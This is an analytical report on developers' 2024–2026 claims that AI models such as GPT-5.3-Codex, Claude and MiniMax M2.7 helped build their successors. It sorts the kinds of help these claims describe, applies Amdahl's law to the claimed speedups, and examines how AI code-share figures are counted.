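# Developers' claims that AI models helped build their successors, 2024–2026

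## How a model is built and what helping to build one can mean

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and operate other software. Their developers include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex; Google; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. A model that can write software can also write software used to build its successor, the next model its developer trains. Since 2024, these companies have said more and more often that their models do this. Their statements range from one sentence in a product launch to detailed measurements, and they describe very different kinds of help.

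Many of these claims touch on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines this as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that Anthropic's systems have not reached that point and may never do so. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some other companies use the term more loosely, for any case in which AI feeds into the improvement of models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. On the loose definition, then, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years. The strict definition is more useful because it identifies something that no company says it has done.

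### From raw data to a released model

The big commercial developers publish little about how they train their models, so the fullest descriptions come from open projects, whose teams release their data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six such models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. These projects are smaller than those that produce a new Claude or GPT, but the main stages are probably much the same.

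A team first gathers web pages, code and scientific papers, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each kind the model will train on. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments. Testing every mixture at full size would be too expensive, so the K2-Horizon team used small experiments to predict a full-sized model's scores and chose its mixture based on those predictions. Older models already contribute at this stage. The team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which usually means text that a language model has generated or rewritten.

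Building a model also requires training code and a cluster of hundreds or thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) that work as one machine. Engineers write software that splits the calculation among the chips, keeps them busy and recovers when some fail. This systems engineering is difficult, and much of it is not visible in the finished model.

Pre-training is the main training run and takes most of the computing power. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, trained for about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. People have to monitor the run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of the tasks in AI research, describes this job as catching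 problems as they emerge and getting the run back on track. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls it tricky work that depends on rules of thumb and on-the-fly interventions. During the run, the team saves checkpoints, which are usable copies of the model at that point in training. The K2-Horizon team published 380 checkpoints across its six models.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully selected dataset. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that for leading coding models, this dataset contains hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of software agents at work. The K2-Horizon team also used mid-training to increase the amount of text its largest model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

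Post-training teaches the model to do jobs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a practice setting such as a sandboxed computer or a search engine, a checking program scores each attempt, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialist versions of its largest model this way, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning. It merged the five into a single model within minutes, then corrected the remaining weaknesses with worked examples. Somebody has to invent the tasks, write checkers that a model cannot fool and choose the settings, and much of this is trial and error. The reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics failed on the smallest K2-Horizon model, and the team worked around this by alternating mathematics with coding. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different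 settings.

Throughout development, a team tests checkpoints to see whether training is working and whether the model has lost any skills. Choosing the tests is itself a research problem. Ettinger and colleagues found that small trial models can score no better than chance on some tasks, so they had to develop substitute measures before they could use these models to compare recipes.

A trained model is a set of numbers and cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, files and instructions and carries out the actions the model requests. A model can be good at a task in one harness and poor at it in another. The merged K2-Horizon model had trouble with harness formats it had not been trained on, and the team used the last round of worked examples partly to fix that. The last stage is deployment, in which engineers compress the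 model so that it costs less to run, check its safety, put it on servers and keep the service running as demand rises and falls.

Dividing the work into stages helps explain it but is a poor way to measure it, because people write experiment code at nearly every stage. Epoch AI therefore sorted more than sixty tasks by activity: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results and communicating them. It also rated how far AI had taken over each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, says that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop.

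### Four claims that headlines run together

"AI helped build the new model" can mean that AI wrote a product that uses a model, wrote code used in training, helped run or debug a training run, or chose the design of the next model. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Product work is the furthest from the model itself. According to Anthropic, in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in its API, the interface through which customers' programs use Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The next Claude could have come out of training exactly the same without these fixes.

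The evidence on training code comes from OpenAI, which sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of task. In January 2026 the largest category was research and infrastructure code, and the volume has grown since. Some of this code trains models, and some presumably runs small experiments that lead nowhere. OpenAI does not say how much ended up in a main training run. Company-wide totals are even harder to interpret. Anthropic credits Claude with more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase, but does not separate product code from training code.

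Claude helped with running and debugging at Anthropic, for example, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text for context. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This kind of help contributes directly to making models because training stops when a job crashes, though it still served a plan that people had drawn up. It is less clear how well AI does such work in general. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues described the data on its effectiveness at monitoring and troubleshooting as limited.

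No developer is known to have claimed that AI chose the next model's design without human direction. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's goal for March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that target in a livestream in October 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

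Anthropic does not claim to have crossed that line either. It sees large gaps in Claude's judgement in choosing goals. In its most ambitious published example, an AI safety project, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The press reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, a figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reported that "leads" means doing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. Even Musk's statement in March 2026 that humans at xAI are "gradually getting less and less in the loop" implies that they are still involved.

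Some evidence fits more than one category. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and concluded that AI was "radically changing" the work of software developers. That finding could reflect any mixture of product and training work, and outsiders can seldom tell which. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access inside Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative before *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) was published.

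### How a model can work on "itself"

A model cannot act before it exists, but a checkpoint saved partway through training can help to improve the final version. A developer can put the checkpoint in a harness and give it the logs of the run that is still going. If the checkpoint finds a fault, an engineer can apply the fix, and the final version is better as a result. Because the early and late versions share a name, people say that the model worked on itself, as OpenAI did when it called its coding model "instrumental in creating itself" in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026).

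The training program changes the checkpoint's numbers, in a run that people started. The checkpoint itself affects the result only through the code, analysis or advice it supplies. Every model also builds on an earlier version of itself in a more ordinary sense. Each stage of training starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so the later version inherits the earlier one's numbers whether or not anyone used the earlier one to help build it.

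The helper can also be an older model, already on sale, that works on a successor with a different name. When judging a claim, the helper's age matters less than the job it did. A checkpoint that tidies up the harness improves the product but doesn't change its successor's internal numbers. If it finds a bug that was spoiling the training data, the successor itself may improve.

### Why a faster step need not mean a faster project

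Even large and genuine help with one kind of work may do little for the whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the arithmetic:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the affected work, s is how many times faster that work becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole project. If the original time is 1, the unaffected work still takes 1 − p and the accelerated work takes p/s. S is the original time divided by the sum of these two.

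Suppose that coding took half the time on a project (p = 0.5) and that AI makes coding eight times faster (s = 8). The project now takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of its former time, so the overall speedup S is about 1.8. Infinitely fast coding would raise S only to 2. Coding now takes a ninth of the project's new total time, so nearly all further savings would have to come from the other eight ninths.

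Anthropic found that once its staff produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and names computing power as a further limit. The Olmo 3 schedule shows why computing power matters. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, and about 47 of them went on pre-training, mid-training and a short extension stage. Writing code faster does not shorten these stages unless the new code makes the chips do more per hour.

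The formula assumes that a project stays the same when part of it takes less effort, but people often take on more work. Anthropic's staff have used Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup that they would otherwise have skipped. Producing eight times as much code therefore doesn't mean coding eight times as fast, and a count of code should not be used directly as s in the formula. Thomas Kwa, who has applied bottleneck reasoning to Anthropic's code output, cautions that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

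### The main claims by date

| Date | Developer | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude writes a low single-digit percentage of merged code (figure published in 2026) | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | An intern-level AI research assistant is plausible by September 2026, an AI researcher by March 2028 | Engadget |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | A survey of 132 staff finds AI "radically changing" software work | Anthropic |
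| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself" | OpenAI |
| By March 2026 | Google | AI generates half of new code | Chan and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | The median of 130 research staff estimates about four times the output with AI | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | xAI | Humans are "less and less in the loop" on Grok | ABC News |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude writes more than 80% of merged code | Anthropic |
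| September 2026 | OpenAI | The company has an automated "research intern" | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of model research and development, under supervision | Huamani |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | METR publishes an outside assessment of AI's effect on the company's research pace | METR |

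## Launch statements that a model helped create itself

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, Codex. In the launch post OpenAI called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results, and the company said they were "blown away" by how much this had sped up the work. The post also lists examples of how they used it.

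### The tasks behind the phrase

In the list, a model's context is all the text available to it when it answers, such as instructions, files and earlier messages. The harness assembles, or "renders", that text. A cache lets servers reuse calculations when a request begins with text they have already processed, so a low hit rate means they are repeating work. Alpha testing is an early trial of a product before general release.

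| Task OpenAI named | Stage | What the work affects |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and debugging the training run | Training | The model |
| Tracking patterns over the course of training | Training | The model, if researchers acted on them |
| Analysing the quality of interactions and proposing fixes | Testing | The model, if the fixes went into training |
| Building applications that show how the model's behaviour differs from earlier models' | Testing | Researchers' understanding of the model |
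| Optimising and adapting the harness | Harness | The product |
| Finding bugs in how context is rendered | Harness | The product |
| Finding the cause of low cache hit rates | Deployment | Cost and speed of the service |
| Scaling GPU clusters as traffic surges | Deployment | Reliability of the service |
| Writing classifiers for alpha-test logs | Product analysis | What OpenAI knows about its users |
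| Building data pipelines and charts for alpha-test results, and summarising them | Product analysis | What OpenAI knows about its users |

The claim that GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself depends mostly on the monitoring and debugging, because catching a fault in the training run could have changed the model. OpenAI gives no example of such a fault. It also doesn't describe the fixes that Codex proposed after analysing interactions, or say whether anyone adopted them.

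The engineering examples, including the harness work, are about the product. The cluster scaling happened during the launch, after the model was finished, so it cannot have helped create the model.

OpenAI describes the alpha-test work in the most detail. One researcher wanted to know how much more the new model got done per conversational turn. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote several simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, pleased and displeased replies, and signs of progress. It ran them over all the session logs and reported that users were happier and that the agent made more progress with fewer questions. The model was in effect evaluating its own performance, and OpenAI does not mention anyone checking the rules against logs that a person had read.

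It is also unclear which model did some of these jobs, because Codex is an agent that can run on different models. The opening of the post credits "early versions" of GPT-5.3-Codex with debugging the training, but the detailed examples credit the training and harness work only to "Codex". They name GPT-5.3-Codex only for the cluster scaling and the two alpha-test jobs. An older model may therefore have provided some of the help with training, which would make "creating itself" less accurate.

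The tasks on OpenAI's list don't include choosing the model's design or writing its training data. Synthetic training text of the kind the K2-Horizon team used arguably shapes a successor more directly than any of those tasks.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI concluded that the new abilities had produced "powerful acceleration of our research, engineering, and product teams", but did not quantify the acceleration. The only measured time in the examples is the "under three minutes" Codex took to summarise the main findings from thousands of alpha-test data points. OpenAI did not estimate in the post how long the data scientist would have needed alone. It also announced there that the model now runs 25% faster for Codex users, and credited infrastructure improvements without saying whether Codex contributed to them.

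A baseline would matter most for the debugging. By finding a fault in the training run, Codex could have saved OpenAI an hour or a week of a large cluster's time, depending on when an engineer would otherwise have noticed it, and the post is compatible with either. It also gives no count of failures, such as false alarms or wrong fixes, which take up the time of the people who have to check them.

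OpenAI reports that many of its researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months earlier. These first-hand accounts are some evidence, but OpenAI chose which ones to report and published them in an advertisement for the tool.

### The risk assessment published the same day

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's risks, alongside the launch post. AI self-improvement is a category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding which abilities call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level in that category if it is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI ruled this out for GPT-5.3-Codex based on two tests.

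In Monorepo-Bench, a model receives a copy of a large internal codebase and a description of a change, and must make the change well enough to pass hidden tests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The other test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 real problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model gets the code and experiment records, and has one attempt to explain what went wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly below its predecessor on this test.

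The card does not contradict the launch post, because a model can help with many jobs without being able to replace an engineer. But OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests the skill that the launch post puts first, working out why something in training has gone wrong. If GPT-5.3-Codex was no better at this than GPT-5.2-Codex, it is odd that it was the first model to be instrumental in its own creation. OpenAI rated both models below High on self-improvement.

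The test may partly explain this. It has only 20 problems, so a single answer changes the score by five percentage points. OpenAI later stopped using it because some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Real work also allows for more mistakes, since engineers can correct a model and let it try again.

The benchmark scores in the launch post suggest another explanation, that "first" may describe a change in how OpenAI's staff worked more than a jump in the model's research ability. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work through typed commands, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% against 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 56.8% against 56.4%. A model with those scores could well be newly useful for watching logs and running jobs but no better at diagnosing the hardest problems.

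### Whether ordinary tasks can matter

Some headlines stayed close to OpenAI's wording, such as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment*. Others went as far as "Codex built itself". Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the latter claim an overstatement on the day of the launch. It noted that OpenAI had not claimed that the model built itself, and that some other software companies now use such tools in similar ways, to manage deployments, debug, and handle test results. Landymore similarly argued in *OpenAI's Latest AI Was Created Using "Itself," Company Claims* that the model had helped human coders with some of their tasks, which is far from recursive self-improvement.

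This objection is right about the tasks, since nearly everything in the table would be familiar to an engineer at a bank or an online shop. The best reply is that the importance of a routine job depends on what the job is for. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex Wants to be More than a Coding Copilot*, Waters allowed that the claim might describe "internal dogfooding rather than AI recursion" (dogfooding is a company's use of its own products), but argued that AI tools were now speeding up the creation of the next AI tools and shortening release cycles. Faster debugging gives an online shop a better website, but it may give an AI developer a better debugger to use on its next training run.

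The reply makes the claim worth taking seriously, but its significance depends on how much time Codex saved, which nobody reported. If Codex saved a few days out of months of work, the effect on the next model would be slight. Waters offers no measurement of release cycles, and OpenAI does not say in its post how long the model would have taken to build without Codex.

### Cowork, a product that Claude Code wrote

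Anthropic's staff had made a similar-sounding claim about three weeks earlier, but about a product. Cowork is an agent that helps people who do not program with tasks such as tidying a downloads folder or turning screenshots into a spreadsheet. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote on X that Claude Code had built "all" of it. Axios ran the headline *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026).

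Other reports used slightly more cautious wording. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* quotes Cherny as saying that Claude Code wrote "pretty much" all of the code, and Fortune (2026) reported that the team had "largely" used Claude Code for the legwork. Felix Rieseberg, who worked on Cowork, said that people told Claude what they needed and steered it as it wrote the code, spending more time on product and architecture decisions than on individual lines.

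The week and a half that Rieseberg cited covers only the last stretch of a longer project. The Decoder reported that the team had already built prototypes and explored ideas before that sprint, and that Claude Code gave them an extensive foundation to build on. The team released an unpolished research preview, at first only to Mac users who subscribed to one of Anthropic's paid plans.

In some ways this is better evidence than OpenAI's post, because there is a finished product, a rough duration and an account of what people did, although there is no estimate of how long the same team would have taken by hand. But it is not evidence that a model helped make another model, because Cowork is a harness with a friendlier interface, and writing it did not change the Claude model that runs inside it. The phrase "wrote itself" is also an exaggeration, since one program wrote most of a different one.

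### MiniMax and M2.7

The Chinese developer MiniMax used stronger wording than OpenAI, calling M2.7 "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution". CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) covered the statement on 18 March 2026. MiniMax also gave more detail than OpenAI, including some numbers.

An internal version of M2.7 built a harness for MiniMax's researchers. As MiniMax describes its reinforcement-learning team's use of the harness, a researcher first discusses an experimental idea with the agent. The agent then helps search the literature, prepares the data, launches the experiment and monitors it. When something goes wrong, it reads the logs, looks for the cause, corrects the code and submits the change. Researchers step in for discussions and critical decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of the work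 in this workflow.

The 30% to 50% figure for M2.7 has no stated unit. It could be a share of the steps, of the hours people used to spend or of the code, and these could differ a lot. The most favourable reading is a share of the hours, and Amdahl's law gives a rough upper limit on the speedup in that case. If M2.7 did its part instantly, the workflow would run about 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The actual speedup would be smaller, because the agent takes time to work and training experiments take time to run on the chips.

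In MiniMax's most concrete example, M2.7 ran an experiment by itself for more than 100 rounds, trying to raise a model's programming scores. In each round it studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the harness code, ran the tests, and kept or reversed the change depending on the result. It found better settings for how the model picks its next word, wrote more specific working instructions, and added a check for the agent getting stuck in a loop. Scores on internal tests rose by 30%.

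All of these changes were to the software and settings around a model and left its parameters unchanged. A process that keeps whatever raises the score on a set of tests will also partly adapt to those tests, and MiniMax reports no result on problems excluded from the process, so the gain in ordinary use could be well below 30%.

The company also entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions from a public benchmark, each small enough to run on one GPU. Over three 24-hour trials, M2.7 won medals at an average rate of 66.6%, compared with 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.2% for GPT-5.4. This is useful evidence that M2.7 can do machine-learning work unaided, and unlike the other figures, it includes a comparison. But the entries were separate projects that did not improve M2.7.

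The Decoder reported in *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* that M2.7 had improved its reward-based training "on its own". In MiniMax's more modest account, its researchers set the direction and made the important decisions. The company believes later systems will handle data, training and evaluation without human involvement.

### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI's next claims were narrower and easier to assess. In *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026), the company said that the model had "helped improve the infrastructure that serves it", and gave an example. OpenAI used to divide the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks so that large and small requests could share the chip, but no fixed number suits every pattern of traffic. According to the post, Codex analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing the work, which made token generation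 more than 20% faster.

The July post, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), credits more to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released that month. Sol rewrote OpenAI's production kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. This and Sol's other kernel improvements cut the cost of serving models by 20%. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5.6 models specifically to write kernels and invested in software to check them, since a fast kernel can still get the arithmetic wrong.

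Sol also worked on its own draft model, a small model that runs beside the main one and predicts several tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions together, which is quicker than producing the tokens one at a time. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It then started and monitored the training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The new draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

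This is much closer to a model building a model than anything in the February post. Sol made design choices, ran experiments and managed a training run, but for a draft model rather than the main one. Because the main model still checks every guess, a better draft model makes Sol cheaper and faster to run but no more capable. OpenAI says little about what its engineers did on the project, so it is hard to tell how much Sol did "autonomously". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published three weeks earlier, states that none of the three models reached High on self-improvement.

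OpenAI's statements became more specific between February and July. By July, they named a change, explained how it worked and gave its measured effect. They still compared only the system before and after the change, and did not compare the work with and without the model. Performance engineers would have looked for savings without the model, and might have found some of the same ones. The precise figures all concern serving finished models. Faster generation could also help training, because a model produces huge numbers of attempts in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not claim this in either post.

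OpenAI became less forthcoming about how it trained its models. The launch post for its next flagship, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the September model to "years of research and big bets" and does not claim that the model helped to create itself. OpenAI came closest to that claim in a briefing to reporters. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said that Astra was its first model whose training was supervised in significant part by other models. That could mean watching for technical faults, grading answers or looking for misbehaviour, which are very different jobs. The run used more than 100,000 GPUs, so even a modest improvement in catching faults could have been valuable.

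The tests in Astra's system card are more informative than the launch material. OpenAI replaced OpenAI-Proof Q&A with a set of 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports a score of 78.05%, equivalent to solving 32 of the 41. This was a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but below the level that would indicate High capability. Astra also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single GPU, though OpenAI cautions that this does not show the model can design and run training at full scale. By September, the evidence that a model could debug OpenAI's experiments was much better than it had been in February, when the company made the stronger claim.

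Later that month OpenAI said that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern". According to Fortune, OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". This is consistent with a rating below High, since an intern who needs direction is not equivalent to a mid-career engineer. OpenAI also published usage figures for its whole research organisation. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that the median researcher using coding agents used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

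These figures cover a whole organisation over time, which makes them harder to cherry-pick than a few examples in a launch post. They show that OpenAI's researchers came to rely heavily on agents within a few months. But running time and spending are inputs, so an agent that works for eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the 3.1 as one that works for eight hours and finds the bug holding up a training run.

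## Counts of how much code AI writes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Developers also report how much of their code AI writes, usually as a code share, which is the fraction of a stated body of code that the company attributes to AI. Published shares range from just over a quarter at Google in October 2024 to more than 90% at Anthropic in September 2026.

These figures aren't directly comparable because they count different things. Some cover a single engineer or team. Others cover merged code, which is code accepted into a company's shared codebase, and a few also include scripts run once and thrown away. In January 2026 alone, people at Anthropic put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%" and at 70% to 90%.

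### Google and OpenAI

Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of new code across the company, and Chan and colleagues gave the share as half in March 2026. Google's engineers also maintain a search engine, an office suite and a phone operating system, so the code behind its AI models is only part of the total. The share could have risen this much without much change in how Google builds Gemini, its family of language models.

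"New code" is also a loose term. Early coding assistants mostly suggested the next few words or lines while an engineer typed, and a company could count the characters the engineer accepted. An agent can write whole files without anyone typing, so counting lines or finished changes makes more sense. If a company switches units, the AI share it reports can change even when its engineers work as before. Google's two percentages are good evidence that AI writes much more of its code than it used to, but weak evidence that the share exactly doubled.

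The best-known OpenAI figure covers only one person. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026), Nolan quoted an OpenAI researcher who posts on X as Roon: "100%, I don't write code anymore." People who have stopped writing code are the most likely to post about it, so the quote is weak evidence about Roon's colleagues. OpenAI's own statistics on its researchers' agents are much broader, covering running hours and types of task, but they cannot be converted into a share of code because they leave out the code people wrote themselves.

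### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has given more figures than the other two companies, and for more kinds of code. In May 2025 Boris Cherny said that Claude Code wrote about 80% of its own code. A high share is to be expected, since the team that builds a coding agent has good reason to use it constantly.

By late January 2026, Cherny had not edited any code by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared codebase) in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. He said the share across the rest of Anthropic was "pretty much 100%". A company spokesperson gave Nolan a lower range of 70% to 90%, and the figure for Claude Code itself was about 90%. Cherny's figure for his own work is believable, but his estimate for the company was unreliable.

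Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* put the share at more than 80% of the lines merged in May. This shows no clear rise from the January range, probably because the report used a strict definition and the spokesperson was counting something different.

The highest company-wide figure for a stated month comes from Anthropic's stock market listing documents, which carry legal liability for false statements. In the amended version of 2 November, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the French trade publication LeMagIT put the 90% figure in a headline the next day, in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

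| Period | AI share | Code covered | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code, whole company | Anthropic, in June 2026 |
| May 2025 | About 80% | Claude Code | Cherny |
| October 2025 | 90% | Code of most teams | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| January 2026 | 100% | Cherny's own code | Cherny |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Rest of the company | Cherny |
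| January 2026 | 70–90% | Whole company | A spokesperson |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic, in June 2026 |
| By June 2026 | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments | Anthropic's leaders |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the company's code | Anthropic's stock market filing |

Headlines have often misdescribed Anthropic's code as Claude's own. LeMagIT's headline refers to "Claude's code", and The Next Web's is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, although the article correctly describes the figure as a share of Anthropic's production codebase. That codebase holds far more than the software that trains models, and nobody writes the model itself line by line.

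### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, he added that AI could be writing "essentially all" code by March 2026.

In October 2025, Amodei told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff at the company's Dreamforce conference that AI was generating about 90% of the code for most teams at Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Amodei acknowledged that some people thought the prediction had been wrong, but called it "absolutely true now" at Anthropic and several of its partner companies.

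The forecast was far too high for software in general. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, estimated in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar figure. In January 2026, Nolan said many software companies were still reporting significantly lower shares than the leading AI labs.

At Anthropic, the share of code written by AI in most teams may differ from the share for the whole company. If AI wrote 90% of the code in three fifths of the teams and 60% in the rest, and all teams produced the same amount of code, the company's share would be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. That would fit both Amodei's statement in October and the spokesperson's range in January.

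Anthropic's first company-wide figure above 90% for a stated month is the one for September 2026, a year after the forecast's deadline. The second half of the forecast, "essentially all" code by March 2026, was further off. In May 2026, the company attributed a little over 80% of merged lines to Claude. The best defence of the forecast is that the strict count misses some AI-written code and the true share passed 90% earlier, which may well be true. But Amodei was already claiming in October 2025 that the prediction had come true within Anthropic, and the only support offered was a figure for most teams.

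### How a company decides who wrote a line

A finished file of code contains no record of who typed each line. To calculate the share written by AI, a company usually combines several kinds of records made while people worked. An agent can log its edits, an editing program can record which suggestions an engineer accepted, and a commit message can name the tool that produced a change. If none of these records exists, a classifier can estimate from the code's style whether AI wrote it.

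All of these methods miss some AI-written code. If an engineer pastes a function from a chat window into a file, the editing program may register it as human work. Code with mixed authorship is even harder to count, because someone has to decide in advance which lines count as the AI's. Claude might draft fifty lines and an engineer rewrite ten, or an engineer might write fifty and have Claude rename a variable in every one.

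Anthropic explains its method only in a footnote to the June report. The figure of more than 80% is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its attribution pipeline misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated code, which conventional programs produce by rule, for example from a template. No person typed these lines, but they count in the total and so lower Claude's share.

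Both points are sound, and both mean that the true share is higher, but other errors can inflate the figure. If Claude moves a 10,000-line file to a new folder, a simple count of added lines could credit it with 10,000 lines that people wrote years ago. Bulk reformatting can have the same effect. The footnote does not cover such cases, so although the 80% figure is probably an underestimate, it isn't a guaranteed minimum.

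The footnote also explains why Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a higher estimate, that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. Their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure excludes. Excluding throwaway scripts is sensible for software that customers depend on, but it omits much of the relevant work in research, where a researcher may write dozens of short programs to run an experiment or plot its results and never merge any of them. The 80% figure is better measured, but the higher estimate may better reflect the code used to work out how to build the next model.

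### One month's code, four shares

An invented example shows how much the definition matters. A company merges 1,000,000 lines of code in a month. AI wrote 750,000 of them, but the company recorded only 600,000 as AI-written. Conventional programs generated another 150,000, and people typed the remaining 100,000. During the same month, AI wrote 1,000,000 lines of scripts that nobody merged.

| What the company counts | Calculation | AI share |
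|---|---|---|
| AI lines on record, out of all merged lines | 600,000 / 1,000,000 | 60% |
| All AI lines, out of all merged lines | 750,000 / 1,000,000 | 75% |
| All AI lines, out of merged lines that AI or people wrote | 750,000 / 850,000 | 88% |
| The same, with the AI-written scripts added | 1,750,000 / 1,850,000 | 95% |

The company could truthfully announce any of these figures. Anthropic's June figure follows the definition in the top row, while its leaders' estimate is closer to the bottom one. The company could go from 60% to 75% by repairing its records, without anyone working differently. A single batch adding another 500,000 lines of auto-generated code would cut the share in the top row from 60% to 40%.

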